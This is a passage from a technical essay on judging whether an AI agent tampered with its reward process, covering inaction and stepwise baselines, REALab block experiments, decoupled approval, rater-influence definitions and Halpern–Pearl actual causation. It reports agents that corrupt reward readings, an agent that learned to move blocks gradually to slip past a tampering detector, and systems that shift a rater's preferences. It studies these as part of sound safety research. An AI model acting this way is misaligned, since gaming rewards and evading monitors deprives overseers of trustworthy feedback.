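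But the exact value can change a lot. If there are no hidden causes and the remaining randomness is real, only the known circumstances carry over from the actual episode to the imagined one. The probability of necessity is then the probability that a camera survives under inaction, which is 0.9 for our camera.

I don't think the probability of necessity is enough on its own to assign blame. Suppose the robot's policy raises the failure rate only from 10% to 11%. The probability of necessity is still 0.9 if chance is redrawn, because the camera would probably not have failed had the robot done nothing. If the world is deterministic and the robot never prevents failures, the probability is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. The policy adds one percentage point to the failure rate in both cases, and that increase is a better guide to how much the robot matters.

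Watson and Beckers also consider a middle case in which hidden circumstances affect the odds but never make an outcome certain. Suppose the chance of failure stays between 5% and 95% in all hidden circumstances, with or without the robot's actions. If we also assign the policies at random, Watson and Beckers' method narrows the range for our camera from 0.6–1 to 0.76–0.94. But we would have to justify the 5% with something other than the overall failure rates.

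### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which agents can physically corrupt their feedback. An agent moves around a 3D room collecting apples, and its reward is stored as the distance between two blocks in the same room, a base block and an offset block. The system records a reward by moving the offset block to the right distance from the base block's original position, and reads it by measuring the actual distance between the blocks.

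If the system writes a reward of 1 and the agent drags the offset block five units further away, the reading is 6 until the next write puts the block back in the right place. But if the agent drags the base block five units in the opposite direction, this reading and every later one are too high by 5, because the system still uses the base block's original position when it writes.

Kumar and colleagues measure corruption as the gap between the value the system wrote and the value the agent later read. The gap measures how wrong the reading was, but doesn't identify what made it wrong. An agent exploring at random may knock a block over, and in some environments blocks may move by themselves. Like the starting-state baseline, this measure doesn't compare the agent's action with an alternative.

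The researchers describe three agents in a task with small apples worth 1 and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. An agent trained on the reward readings went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, although it could in theory have jammed the reading to make the demonstrator easier to imitate. The third agent received a score for how good each action was in the long run and tried to maximise only the next score. It collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked up the block and carried it.

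Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions that the feedback needs, so they recommend comparing both corruption and task performance with those of a baseline agent. Unlike an idle robot, the baseline agent is also trying to do the job.

### How often the agents tampered

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) report the rates for this task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. Their reference agent learned from the true rewards through a secure channel, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks.

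| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent, trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The reference agent corrupted the reading in 6% of episodes. An agent can evidently disturb the blocks while collecting apples, so a corrupted reading is weak evidence of an incentive to tamper. If we use this 6% as $p_0$, the standard agent's rate of 78% is 72 points higher, and at least 72/78, or 92%, of its tampering episodes would have been clean with the reference agent in its place. For decoupled approval with Q-learning, this lower limit is only one half.

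Uesato and colleagues didn't report results for an idle agent, which would presumably leave the blocks almost undisturbed. If an idle agent were the baseline, the reference agent would be responsible for most of its 6%. That baseline is reasonable if we want to know what moved the blocks, but not if we want to know whether a training method encourages tampering.

The approval agents learn from a supervisor's score for each action. In these experiments, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, with nothing added to penalise tampering. An ordinary approval agent receives a score for the action it is taking. If grabbing a block adds 50 to the reading, the agent learns that grabbing scores well.

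A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one and asks about the other. Grabbing the block still adds 50, but the bonus goes to whichever action the agent asked about, so grabbing gains no advantage on average. The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. This assumption would fail if the agent had persuaded a rater to approve only of persuasion.

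The difference between the standard and decoupled agents is large enough to be convincing. The smaller differences are less certain, since most results are averages over two training runs. The standard agents' tampering rates varied by 20% over three runs, while those of the other agents varied by less than 3% between runs.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a network to detect tampering and ended the episode whenever it raised the alarm. It caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that it hadn't trained on. But an agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the alarm. An investigator who relied on the alarm to estimate the failure rate would have missed more than half the tampering.

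### Pressing reset less often than chance

The choice of reference policy matters even more in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, where agents with a reset action pressed it less often than a uniformly random policy would, yet learned much less. From the presses alone, we might conclude that the agents had little tendency to use the reset, but other reference policies lead to very different conclusions.

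| Reference policy | Steps spent on reset | Conclusion about the agents' 7.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses uniformly among the seven actions | 14.3% | They pressed less than chance |
| Agents trained with a reset that does nothing | 0.004% | They pressed about 2,000 times as often |
| Always takes the environment's own no-op | 100% | They pressed far less than an idle agent |
| Always takes a no-op that leaves the reward process alone | 0% | All the presses were their doing |

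The figure is 100% because the researchers attached the reset to the environment's "done" action, which normally has no effect. A policy that does nothing by always choosing "done" would therefore tamper at every step. This no-op fails the check that doing nothing shouldn't affect the sensor, so we can discard that comparison.

Counting presses is also misleading, because one press can change what the agent is rewarded for during the rest of the episode. The agent has four "needs", for new views, pickups, drops and toggles (opening or closing a door, for example), and it gets a reward for reducing them. At the start of an episode, one press empties all four and gives a reward of about 0.64, the most this part of the reward can give in a whole episode. Only the need for new views refills, so after that press the agent gets no further bonus for picking up a key or opening a door, although it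 can still get the reward for finishing the task.

A random policy would almost always do this damage too. Its chance of pressing reset at least once in the first 20 steps is $1 - (6/7)^{20}$, or about 95%. So a rate below random is not evidence that the agents left the reward process intact.

The strongest comparison is with agents for which the reset did nothing, because the two groups differ only in what the action does. Agents solved the task in 4 of 20 training runs when the reset worked and in all 20 when it did nothing, which is good evidence that the reset caused the collapse. It is less clear how many of the late presses were attempts to collect reward. The agents' choices were still fairly close to random, so some presses may reflect their failure to learn. Early in training, though, they pressed more often than chance.

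### Which policy counts as natural

The published definitions of influence on a reward process also disagree about the reference policy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider a person whose judgments change over time, with or without an AI system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), they write $\theta_t$ for the person's state of mind at time $t$, which determines how the person evaluates the system's actions. The sequence of these states is $\xi^\theta$. Its distribution under a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing is the natural reward evolution, and a policy $\pi$ influences the reward if

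$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \ne P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first. Bob would have kept his original views if the system had done nothing, so the system has influenced him even though he is now satisfied.

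This definition handles chance properly, since a rater who would have changed anyway doesn't count against the system. But it applies to policies, not single incidents. It also has no threshold, so raising a camera's failure rate from 10% to 10.1% counts as influence just as raising it to 25% does. And it would not count the robot that repairs doomed cameras and breaks an equal number of sound ones, if the failures followed the same pattern as before.

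Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a reference policy to remove the benefit of influence during training. They call the part of the world that the agent shouldn't exploit the delicate state. When they evaluate an action, they replace the actual delicate state with an estimate of how it would naturally have developed. They suggest three ways to get the estimate:

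- Simulate a trusted default policy (the policy baseline).
- Apply a rule for how the state usually changes (the state baseline).
- Assume that it stays as it is (the fixed state).

If the default policy is to do nothing, the policy baseline resembles our inaction baseline, while the fixed state is closer to our starting-state baseline. If a camera fails by chance in 10% of episodes, only the policy baseline would include those failures.

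In a simulated recommendation system where people become more interested in whatever they are shown, all three baselines slowed the drift in people's preferences compared with ordinary training, without much loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Its default policy recommended articles at random, but this also changed people's preferences, so the "natural" preferences in that experiment already included some influence from the system.

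Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the incentive to change the delicate state but doesn't prevent accidental changes. It is safe only if unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. The blocks in REALab were not completely stable, since an agent with nothing to gain from corrupting them still did so in 6% of episodes.

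### A default policy that does its job

The reference policy can be active. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the entrance to a concert and later works at the bar. It gets a reward for serving drinks to people with wristbands, so it gives one to everybody. Their solution, the policy counterfactual, rewards the robot for serving customers who would have had a wristband if it had always checked ID. Handing out extra wristbands then doesn't affect that reward, and the robot serves only people it believes to be adults.

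The robot's duty is to check IDs, so a no-op would be a poor default. If the default were to give out no wristbands, almost nobody would have one, and the robot would lose reward for serving adults.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula also specifies how to handle chance. It estimates the world's starting state from everything the robot has observed, then averages over what could have happened from there under the default policy. For our camera, the result can be either 0.6 or 0.9, depending on when the bad luck occurs.

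Suppose 10% of cameras start with a loose wire that is certain to make them fail, and the robot breaks one in six of the others. In 1,000 episodes, 250 cameras fail, and 100 of those have a loose wire. After a failure, there is therefore a 40% chance that the camera would have failed anyway, and the probability of necessity is 0.6. If the background failures come from lightning during the episode instead, the starting state contains no information about them, so the formula draws the lightning again and gives 0.9, even if the log records a strike.

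When judging a past incident, I would keep the lightning as recorded, since the robot couldn't have affected it. With a human rater, there is often nothing comparable to record. We can't find out whether the rater would have been just as generous on Tuesday afternoon without the agent's flattery, so it is better to report the range from 0.6 to 1 than to pick a number within it.

### Is cleaning the lens tampering?

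All of these comparisons face the objection that agents can change a reward process for good reasons. A robot that wipes a dusty lens may cut the failure rate from 10% to 4%. Under the definition used by Carroll and colleagues, it has influenced the reward process, as has a robot that raises the rate to 25%. They accept this consequence, deliberately include accidental side effects in their definition, and point out that beneficial influence may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

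The objection succeeds against any rule that forbids all differences from inaction. Carroll and colleagues examine such a rule, which lets a system maximise a person's ratings only if the person's judgments develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the rule only allows the system to do nothing. A robot under a similar rule for its camera could not wipe dust off the lens.

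But reward tampering means *inappropriate* influence, so a difference from inaction doesn't by itself prove tampering. For a camera, we can often judge whether the influence was inappropriate by checking whether the change brought it closer to the manufacturer's specification or further from it. Even if the camera improved overall, the robot may still have caused some failures. If the camera fails in 4% of episodes instead of 10%, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the robot may have caused all the remaining failures or none of them.

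Human raters have no specification. Carroll and colleagues propose calling a policy unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. An assistant that teaches a rater to spot programming errors might pass, if the rater would approve both before and after the lessons. Flattery would fail if the rater would reject it when thinking clearly. But a policy fails if the person would prefer inaction in even one reachable state of mind. This makes the test very strict, and in Bob's case only inaction passes.

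They also show that a better formula wouldn't solve the problem by itself. They retell Bob's story with a tired person whom an AI personal trainer can nudge into exercising. Both stories have the same mathematical structure, but many people would welcome the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. The operator therefore can't tell from failure rates or ratings alone whether the influence was legitimate, and has to specify separately which changes to a camera or a rater the agent may make.

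## Using the baseline as the default in a test of actual causation

Baselines and failure rates measure how much difference an agent made to its sensor. They can mislead us when the agent broke the sensor but something else was about to break it anyway. Philosophers and computer scientists handle such cases with definitions of actual causation, the relation between a particular event and another that it brought about. Some of these definitions rely on a default, the value we assume a variable takes when we know nothing special about it. A baseline is an obvious choice for that default.

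### The shelf that would have fallen anyway

Suppose our robot destroys the camera with one blow at step 3. At step 5, a loose shelf falls on the wreckage. It would have crushed the camera if the camera had still been working, and nothing the robot does affects the shelf.

| After step | Actual condition | Starting state | Robot idle since the start | Robot idle in this step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
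| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The charge is 10 if the baseline is the starting state and 0 if it is inaction. Stepwise comparison with rollouts also gives 0, because the predicted condition at the end of step 6 is 0 with or without the blow. Stepwise comparison without rollouts gives 10, all of it for step 3, when the shelf is still up.

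Zero is a fair answer if we care only about having a working camera after step 6. But the robot did break the camera, and the owner lost two steps of use. Averaging over future times, as Krakovna and colleagues do, captures little more than the lost time, so the penalty is $10(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 0.2 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

None of the four methods gets all the simple cases right. The plain stepwise baseline catches this blow but misses the box on the belt. The starting-state baseline catches the box but also wrongly counts dust as the robot's doing.

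### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. It applies to a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that determine their values. Exogenous variables represent background circumstances that the model doesn't explain, and endogenous variables are the ones we want to reason about. For the shelf case, four endogenous variables are enough, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

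- $S$: the robot strikes the camera at step 3.
- $F$: the shelf falls at step 5.
- $K$: the shelf crushes a working camera.
- $B$: the camera is broken at the end of step 6.

The background circumstances set $S$ and $F$. The other two equations are

$$K = F \wedge \neg S, \qquad B = S \vee K$$

If the shelf falls and the robot hasn't struck, the shelf crushes a working camera. The camera ends up broken if either the robot or the shelf breaks it. In the actual situation, the robot strikes ($S=1$), the shelf falls ($F=1$), the shelf doesn't crush a working camera ($K=0$), and the camera ends up broken ($B=1$).

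The notation $[S \leftarrow 0]\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would be true if we replaced the equation for $S$ with the value 0 and left the other equations alone. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, give the 2005 definition in three conditions. The event $X=x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if:

1. $X=x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
2. We can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, $Z$ (which includes $X$) and $W$, and find an alternative value $x'$ for $X$ and values $w$ for $W$, such that
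   - (a) $[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$, and
   - (b) $[X \leftarrow x,\ W' \leftarrow w,\ Z' \leftarrow z^*]\ \varphi$ for every subset $W'$ of $W$ and every subset $Z'$ of $Z$, where $z^*$ stands for actual values.
3. No smaller part of $X=x$ meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

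Condition 2(a) is the but-for test, except that we may change other circumstances before checking whether the candidate matters. On its own, 2(a) would count far too many things as causes, so 2(b) adds a restriction. When the candidate keeps its actual value, the outcome must still occur in the changed circumstances, even if we reset any of the other variables to their actual values.

The 2005 version added the words "every subset of $W$" because of a counterexample. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man uses his own gun to kill the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun was a cause of death, because we could imagine that the second man fired and the third didn't. The 2005 version also requires us to check what happens if only the third man's action changes. The prisoner then survives even though the first man loaded the gun, so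 loading it fails the test.

The robot's strike meets the first condition because the strike and the damage both happened, and the third because a single event has no smaller parts. For the second, we put $F$ in $W$ and set it to 0, so that the shelf stays up. If the robot doesn't strike, the camera survives, which satisfies (a). If it does strike, the camera breaks whatever values $F$ and $K$ have, which satisfies (b). The strike is therefore a cause of the damage. The witness, the alternative situation that shows the dependence, has $S=0$ and $F=0$, meaning that the robot leaves the camera alone and the shelf stays up.

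The falling shelf isn't a cause, because it never crushed a working camera. Keeping the shelf up can save the camera only if the robot also doesn't strike, so we have to put $S$ in $W$ and set $S$ to 0. For (b), we then let the shelf fall, keep $S$ at 0 and return $K$ to its actual value of 0. The camera survives, so (b) is false. Putting $K$ in $W$ doesn't help, because (a) would also require $K$ to be 0.

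This result depends on including $K$. If we wrote only $B = S \vee F$, the strike and the shelf would play the same role in the model and both would be causes. An investigator therefore needs evidence about $K$, such as when the camera's last image arrived.

### Holding facts at their actual values

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the second condition. We may still hold other variables fixed while changing the candidate, but only at the values they actually had:

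$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w^*]\ \neg\varphi$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the actual values of $W$. Part (b) is no longer necessary, because it follows automatically.

Under this version, we can't keep the shelf up because it did fall, so we hold $K$ at 0 and remove the strike. The camera survives, so the strike is still a cause, but the witness is now $S=0$, $F=1$, $K=0$, $B=0$. The shelf's fall is still not a cause, because the robot's blow breaks the camera whatever the shelf does, and holding actual facts fixed can't change that.

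The two versions differ more if we leave out $K$. Under the modified definition, neither the strike nor the shelf is then a cause by itself, but the two together are. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older definitions, so the modified definition is stricter.

The modified definition is also easier to compute, although testing whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model. This doesn't matter with four variables, but it could with a long log of robot actions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the modified definition and lists later refinements, including Sander Beckers's 2025 extension to models in which the same circumstances can lead to different results.

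The modified witness is strange, because the shelf falls on a working camera without crushing it. Any case of preemption will have a similarly strange witness. Whenever the modified definition identifies a cause that the but-for test misses, its witness must violate an equation other than the candidate's. Otherwise, the witness would be the same situation used in the but-for test, and that test would have identified the cause too. This becomes a problem only when we ask how normal the witness is.

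### Allowing only normal alternatives

Suppose someone usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but today gets home at 6:10 because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have got them home by 6:00, yet we blame the traffic. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, uses this example to argue that we tend to imagine changing what was unusual rather than what was routine. He proposes considering only alternatives that are more normal than what happened.

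Halpern and Hitchcock relax this to "at least as normal". They add a normality ranking to the causal model, written $s \succeq s'$ when situation $s$ is at least as normal as situation $s'$. A situation here is any assignment of values to the endogenous variables, including one that breaks the equations. If $s_{\text{actual}}$ is what happened and $s_{\text{witness}}$ is the situation that satisfies condition 2(a), the new requirement is

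$$s_{\text{witness}} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$$

The equations determine what would have happened if the robot had held still, regardless of the ranking. The ranking only limits which alternatives can support a causal claim.

Two situations may also be incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other. Halpern's 2008 version instead ranked every pair in order or tied them. Allowing incomparable pairs makes sense when one situation is more normal in one respect and less normal in another, and there is no good reason to give either respect more weight.

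Nobody could write out most of these rankings in full. Our four variables have 16 possible combinations of values, which we could put in strict order in about $2 \times 10^{13}$ ways. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, suggest assuming that variables typically obey their equations and listing only the exceptions. As a guideline, they also treat one situation as more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If each situation is more typical in some variable, the two are usually incomparable.

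If robots typically leave cameras alone and shelves typically stay up, the 2005 witness, $S=0$ and $F=0$, is more normal than the actual situation in both respects, so the strike remains a cause.

In the modified witness, the robot behaves more typically, but the shelf falls on a working camera without damaging it, which violates the equation for $K$. By the guideline, the witness and the actual situation are incomparable, so the strike no longer counts as a cause and the robot is excused. Halpern reasons similarly about a train that reaches its destination by the right-hand track. He considers it abnormal to imagine that the switch was set to the left but the train didn't take the left-hand track, so the setting of the switch doesn't count as a cause of the arrival.

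Halpern and Hitchcock face this difficulty in an example where an assassin poisons a drink and a backup is ready to do it if the first assassin doesn't. Their witness is a situation in which neither assassin poisons the drink, even though the backup should have. They treat this situation as normal because poisoning is atypical, and they acknowledge that this is an exception to their rule about equations.

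We could make a similar exception by saying that objects typically don't crush cameras. This is less convincing for a shelf than for an assassin, because a heavy shelf that lands on a camera typically does crush it. They also suggest adding a variable for whether the backup was ready and setting it to "not ready". That works with the 2005 definition but not with the modified one, because the backup actually was ready. The 2005 definition is easier to use with a normality ranking in a case like ours.

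### Some causes are better than others

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the same ranking to grade candidate causes, each by its most normal witness if it has several. They expect people to be more willing to call a candidate a cause when its best witness is more normal than its rivals' best witnesses.

Halpern and Hitchcock's legal example involves Anne, who negligently spills gasoline, and Bob, who throws a cigarette into it. Both acts were necessary for the fire. If Bob didn't notice the gasoline, the best witness for Anne's negligence is a situation in which she was careful and Bob was still careless. The best witness for Bob's carelessness is a situation in which he noticed the gasoline but Anne was still negligent. Halpern and Hitchcock rank Bob's kind of carelessness as more typical than negligence, so the first witness is more normal and Anne's negligence is the better cause. They rank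 malice as less typical than negligence, so if Bob threw the cigarette maliciously, his malice becomes the better cause, even though Anne did the same thing.

This gives a less extreme answer for the person who smashes the camera because of our robot's motor noise. The robot's penalty is 10 under the inaction baseline and 0 under the plain stepwise baseline. If unusual noise and deliberate smashing were both necessary, both are causes, but the smashing is the better one because it is less typical. If the robot is always that noisy, the noise may count only as a background condition, like the oxygen that a match needs to start a fire, and not as a cause.

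Grading also weakens the link between an act and its remote effects. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an old Irish case in which a lit match ignited rum aboard a ship, the ship burned, its insurer lost heavily, and a ruined insurance executive committed suicide. The match led to the death only because there was rum nearby, more flammable material near the rum, an insurance policy and an unstable executive. Any witness for the match must include all these unusual circumstances. A witness for the insurer's loss can omit most of them, so the loss is the better cause of the death.

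A robot might similarly damage a camera through a long series of accidents. Under the inaction baseline, the robot receives the full penalty however unlikely the series was. Giving its action a low grade of causation is probably closer to how people would assign blame, but it could also encourage a designer to overlook a robot that had learned to cause damage indirectly.

### The two jobs of a default

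In a causal test, a default can supply the alternative action, $x'$, or help rank the resulting situations. "The robot holds still" could be used either way, but the two uses can give quite different results.

The definition requires only that some alternative action would have prevented the damage, which makes it harder to excuse a robot by choosing a bad comparison. If a robot that hit the camera could have either used its other arm or held still, the option of holding still is enough to make its blow a cause. But the requirement can also be too easy to meet. A robot that stood idle while dust settled on the lens could have wiped it, so its idleness counts as a cause of the dirt. Requiring the alternative action $x'$ to be the no-op prevents this, because an idle robot has already taken the no-op, so there is no different action to compare it with.

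The definition can give the right answer even with a poor no-op. In the earlier example, a robot smashed the camera while holding a heavy load above it. With motors off as the no-op, the plain stepwise penalty for the smash was zero, because the load would have fallen and destroyed the camera anyway. In the causal test, we can compare the smash with switching the motors off while holding fixed the fact that the load stayed up. The camera then survives, so the smash is a cause. But this witness violates the model's equation for the load, which stays in the air without support. Under a strict normality requirement, we might have to reject the witness and excuse the robot again.

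The normality ranking affects the verdict independently of the baseline when the operator tells the robot to dismantle the camera. Suppose the robot obeys at step 3, reducing the camera's condition from 10 to 0, and nothing else would have damaged the camera. Every baseline gives a charge of 10. But if following instructions is normal, a situation in which the robot disobeys and the camera survives is less normal than what happened. That situation therefore doesn't count as a witness, so under this test the robot's action isn't a cause of the camera being in pieces.

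That sounds absurd, since the robot took the camera apart. A referee raised a similar worry with Halpern and Hitchcock, that their account seems to rule out any cause that is typical and whose absence would be atypical. They reply that the equations already represent every dependence equally. Judgments of actual causation are more selective, and one of their proposed purposes is to identify what to correct. This defence is reasonable here. If the instruction was unusual, it is a cause of the damage, because a situation with no instruction and an intact camera is normal. Someone who wants to keep cameras intact should then change the instructions rather than the robot.

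I would still report the two results separately. Reward tampering requires that the robot influenced the reward process and that this influence was inappropriate. The charge and the equations bear on the first condition, and a ranking based on the robot's duties bears on the second. If an investigator combines the results into one verdict of "not a cause", a reader can't tell whether the robot was following orders or never touched the camera.

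A ranking can also go wrong by mixing what usually happens with what should happen. In *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, Beckers and Vennekens (2015) object that Halpern and Hitchcock's then-unpublished paper uses one ranking for both. They represent what usually happens with ordinary probabilities and norms with a second set, which describes how the system ought to behave.

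For a robot that has smashed a camera nearly every day this week, we might write

$$\text{Smash} : 0.9\ \{0.01\}$$

The robot smashes the camera with probability 0.9, and would do so with probability 0.01 if it behaved properly. In their translation of Halpern and Hitchcock's account, we remove any alternative that is less probable than what happened. If we use only the 0.9, we remove "doesn't smash", which has a probability of 0.1, and have nothing left to compare with the smash. If we apply the norm first, "doesn't smash" has a probability of 0.99 and stays, so the robot's bad habit no longer excuses the smash.

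### What each baseline becomes as a default

Halpern and Hitchcock mention two defaults that resemble our baselines. One is the state of a system at some start time, so that any later change is atypical. The other is how a system develops if nothing disturbs it. Their example is a moving body in Newtonian physics, which by default keeps the same speed and direction.

They don't discuss baselines for side effects, so the matches below are this reference's own inference. The starting-state baseline corresponds to the first default. The inaction baseline corresponds to the second if we treat the robot as the disturbance. The stepwise baseline has no direct equivalent in their paper, but we can read it as undisturbed development that restarts from the actual state before each step. This requires a separate small model for each step, because the normal course of events changes after every action.

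We can test the match on the shelf case, using the 2005 definition.

| Default | What the shelf does by default | Is the strike a cause? | Charge with the matching baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Stays up | Yes | 10 |
| Undisturbed development since the start | Falls at step 5 | No | 0 |
| Undisturbed development during one step | Stays up during step 3 | Yes, of the camera being broken after step 3 | 10 |

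The second row matters most. If the shelf falls by default, keeping it up makes the witness less typical in one respect, while removing the strike makes it more typical in another, so the witness and the actual situation cannot be ranked by typicality. The only other witness has the shelf falling without crushing the camera, which violates an equation. Neither witness counts, so the robot is excused.

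Without the ranking, the strike is a cause under all three defaults, because the equations are the same. The Halpern–Pearl definition corrects the inaction baseline's mistake by letting us set the falling shelf aside. If we use the inaction baseline to rank situations, we can no longer do that, and the mistake returns. An investigator could still count the strike as a cause by treating an attack on the camera as a more serious departure than a shelf that stays up. Halpern and Hitchcock allow such comparisons when there is a good reason, as with negligence and malice. But the reason here would come from the robot's duties, because the baseline doesn't provide one.

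The causal test improves on the starting-state baseline in the dust case. If a clean lens is the default, the dust is atypical and counts as a cause of the poor image. The robot doesn't get the blame merely because the camera changed, since the test applies to a particular event and not to the total change.

The one-step default still misses delayed damage. Once the robot has put a box on the belt, the box keeps moving towards the camera unless something disturbs it, so the collision at step 5 counts as normal. We can find the cause by modelling all six steps together. The camera would have survived if the robot hadn't put the box there, so even the but-for test identifies the right action.

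### Does normality make causation subjective?

Halpern and Hitchcock expect many readers to object that causation is objective and norms are not. If norms help determine causes, causation seems to become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. Two investigators could agree on everything that happened to the camera and still disagree about whether the robot broke it.

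They answer that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". Once we have chosen suitable variables, there is a correct set of equations, and experiments can test them. To test the equations for our camera, an engineer could put a spare one under a similar shelf, keep the robot still and see what happens. Actual causation is a more specialised idea that we use afterwards to assign responsibility. People can also defend or criticise a choice of defaults, as a lawyer would have to do in court.

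I find this convincing about the equations but less so about the defaults. An engineer can test whether a falling shelf crushes a camera, but not whether the fall counts as normal for deciding blame. The robot's manufacturer would prefer a default in which the shelf falls, because that excuses the robot, while the camera's owner would prefer one in which the shelf stays up. Having to give reasons for a default rules out silly choices, but it wouldn't rule out either of these, because both are sensible.

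The best argument for accepting this is that equations alone can't distinguish some cases that people judge differently. Halpern and Hitchcock describe two bodyguards who want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the second adds the poison only after that. Most people don't think the antidote caused the victim to survive, because without it there would have been no poison.

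We can build a version with a camera. The robot puts a steel cover over the camera ($A=1$) and then pulls a shelf down on it ($P=1$), but it would never pull the shelf down without the cover. The camera survives ($V=1$). The equations are

$$P = A, \qquad V = A \vee \neg P$$

If we hold the falling shelf fixed and remove the cover, the camera breaks, so the cover is a cause of the camera's survival. But given that the shelf falls, these equations are the same as in our earlier case if we replace $S$ with $A$, $K$ with $\neg P$ and $B$ with $V$. So under a definition that uses only equations, the robot either gets credit for protecting the camera or is no longer to blame for the earlier strike.

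A normality ranking can separate them. A robot that pulls the shelf down on an uncovered camera behaves less normally than one that does so only when the cover is on, so the witness for the cover doesn't count. Halpern agrees that no version of the definition gives the intuitive answer to the bodyguard case without considerations of normality.

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that causal models should do without defaults. They think the pairs of cases that seem to require defaults have been badly modeled. On their account, norms affect people's causal judgments by making some alternatives come to mind more easily, which is a fact about psychology and not about causation.

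One of Halpern and Hitchcock's own examples supports the first point. A bodyguard adds an antidote to coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, because the definition lets us imagine that an assassin had added poison. Adding a normality ranking removes this result, but so does adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Halpern and Hitchcock call the extra variable arguably preferable. The modified definition avoids the result without either addition, although the antidote and the assassin's decision not to use poison are still parts of a cause together.

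*Following the FAD*, however, reports that accounts with defaults fit ordinary people's causal judgments better than purely structural accounts, which fit them poorly. Blanchard seems to leave room for normality in the psychology of causal judgment. In *Invariance and Causation by Absence*, Blanchard (2021) says that how much normality contributes to our judgments about absences is an empirical question.

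Evidence of this kind can show that defaults help predict whom people will blame, but not that an engineer should use them to find out what broke a camera. When the blow came before the shelf fell, the engineer doesn't need defaults, because a model that records which object hit a working camera already identifies the strike. Defaults are more useful for deciding whether to credit a robot with protecting a camera, as with the steel cover, because rewarding it for every camera it protected would give it an incentive to pull down shelves.

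## When the agent let the sensor fail

A robot can also damage a camera by neglecting it. Suppose again that dust lowers the camera's condition by one point at each step, from 10 to 4 over six steps. This time the robot's job includes wiping the lens after each step, but it spends all six steps sorting parts.

The penalty is still 0 under the inaction baseline, and under the stepwise baseline with or without rollouts. Sorting parts and standing still have the same effect on the lens, so comparing them can't reveal a job the robot leaves undone in both cases.

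A training penalty based on either baseline has the same gap. If a dirty lens hides badly sorted parts, the robot gets more reward by leaving the lens dirty, and the penalty gives it no reason to start wiping.

### Comparing the robot with one that did its job

An engineer can replace the idle robot in the simulation with one that wipes the lens after every step. The simulated camera then stays at 10, so the charge is 10 − 4 = 6. In the other rows below, a blow again permanently removes 3 points.

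| What the robot does | Final condition | Charge if the default is to stand idle | Charge if the default is to wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wipes | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Never wipes and hits the camera once | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Wipes after every step | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wipes after every step and hits the camera once | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The wiping default also catches the blow in the last row, which the inaction baseline misses.

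These charges are the same as the ones measured against the starting state, because the robot's job happens to be keeping the lens as it was. They differ when something outside that job goes wrong. If a shelf crushes the camera while the robot is wiping it, the charge measured against the starting state is 10, but the charge measured against a wiping robot is 0, because wiping doesn't stop a shelf from falling.

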